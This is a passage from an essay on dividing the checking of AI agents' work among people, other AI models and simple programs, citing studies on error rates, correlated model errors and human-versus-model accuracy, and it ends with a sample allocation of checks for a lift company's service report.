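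A company that follows the allocation rule can skip a worthwhile check even if it knows its error rates, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose a faulty page costs the company $2 and its customers $3. The company's benefit from the check is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 × $2 = $0.65, so it skips a $1 check that would save the company and its customers a total of $1.62. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour liability rules and mandatory insurance, which would make the company bear more of the loss. They expect some firms to compete by guaranteeing their agents' results.

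They also worry about where future experts will come from. People learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work, which companies automate first. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports that employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%, a figure their paper cites. This fall in employment doesn't show that expertise has declined. Checking can also train people. In the fact-checking study, raters working alone were right 75% of the time in the first round and 83% in a later one.

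The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues instead that AI should review what AI writes. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". A model produces in seconds as many lines of code as a careful developer writes in a day, a few hundred, so he expects human reviewers to end up approving everything.

AI review makes sense where the reviewer has the evidence and reads it well, as it often does with code, but not for a promise made by phone. Different models also tend to fail on the same items. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, errors correlated at 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and at 0.41 between a model and people. Picking the right answer whenever either one gave it would have produced 75% accuracy with the two models and 78% to 79% with a model and people.

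Human checking need not become the bottleneck, because people don't have to check more just because agents produce more. Measuring an error rate takes about the same number of random checks whether the agent made 1,000 pages or a million. Sampling doesn't repair the faulty pages it misses, but the company can use the results to decide whether to trust the AI check, improve it or stop using the agent for that work. One expert's correction to a written standard can also apply to every later page.

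The shortage of human checking time is therefore most serious where every item matters and each verdict takes a long time, as in medical decisions or legal advice. It is less serious for the ten-second checks that people do well, unless an agent produces more work than people can look at. At ten seconds a page, a person could look at 2,880 pages in an eight-hour day without a break, but would probably stop paying attention long before the end.

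### Checks that people should hand over

The rule also implies that people should give up some checks. If a person rarely catches what the AI misses, the check isn't worth doing, even if it takes little effort. And if the person has the final say, the check can do harm, as with the fake hotel reviews.

The experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some idea of where this applies. People's scores are again majority votes.

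| Task | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 82% | 98% |
| Questions that need a web search | 69% | 87% |
| Questions about a long text | 61% | 81% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 30% | 62% |
| Spotting a hidden agenda in a conversation | 83% | 82% |

The people were not specialists, but GPT-5-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026. The AI's lead is largest on tasks that require patience or many steps of reasoning, and it disappears on tasks that require sensing someone's intentions.

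Ordinary programs are better than people or AI at checks with an exact rule, such as whether a column adds up, a link works or a name appears in a catalogue. They cost almost nothing to run, and their accuracy doesn't drop with repetition. The volunteers who judged edited slides often let defects in page numbers and footers pass, but a program could compare every page number and footer with the original.

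A single document usually needs several kinds of check. For the lift company's service report, the division might look like this:

| Check | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The costs add up and the product names are current | A program | The rule is exact, once the company has updated its catalogue |
| The breakdown figures match a year of service records | An agent | There are too many records for a person to read attentively |
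| The recommendations break no promise to the hospital | The account manager answers one question | The promise is only in her memory |
| The opening suits this client | Marta reads the first paragraph | She can recognise a bad opening but can't write the rule |

The account manager should answer before she sees the recommendations, so that a well-argued case for a higher fee doesn't bias her memory of what she promised. Someone should also occasionally read a randomly chosen report in full, because otherwise nobody would find out if the agent misread the service records.
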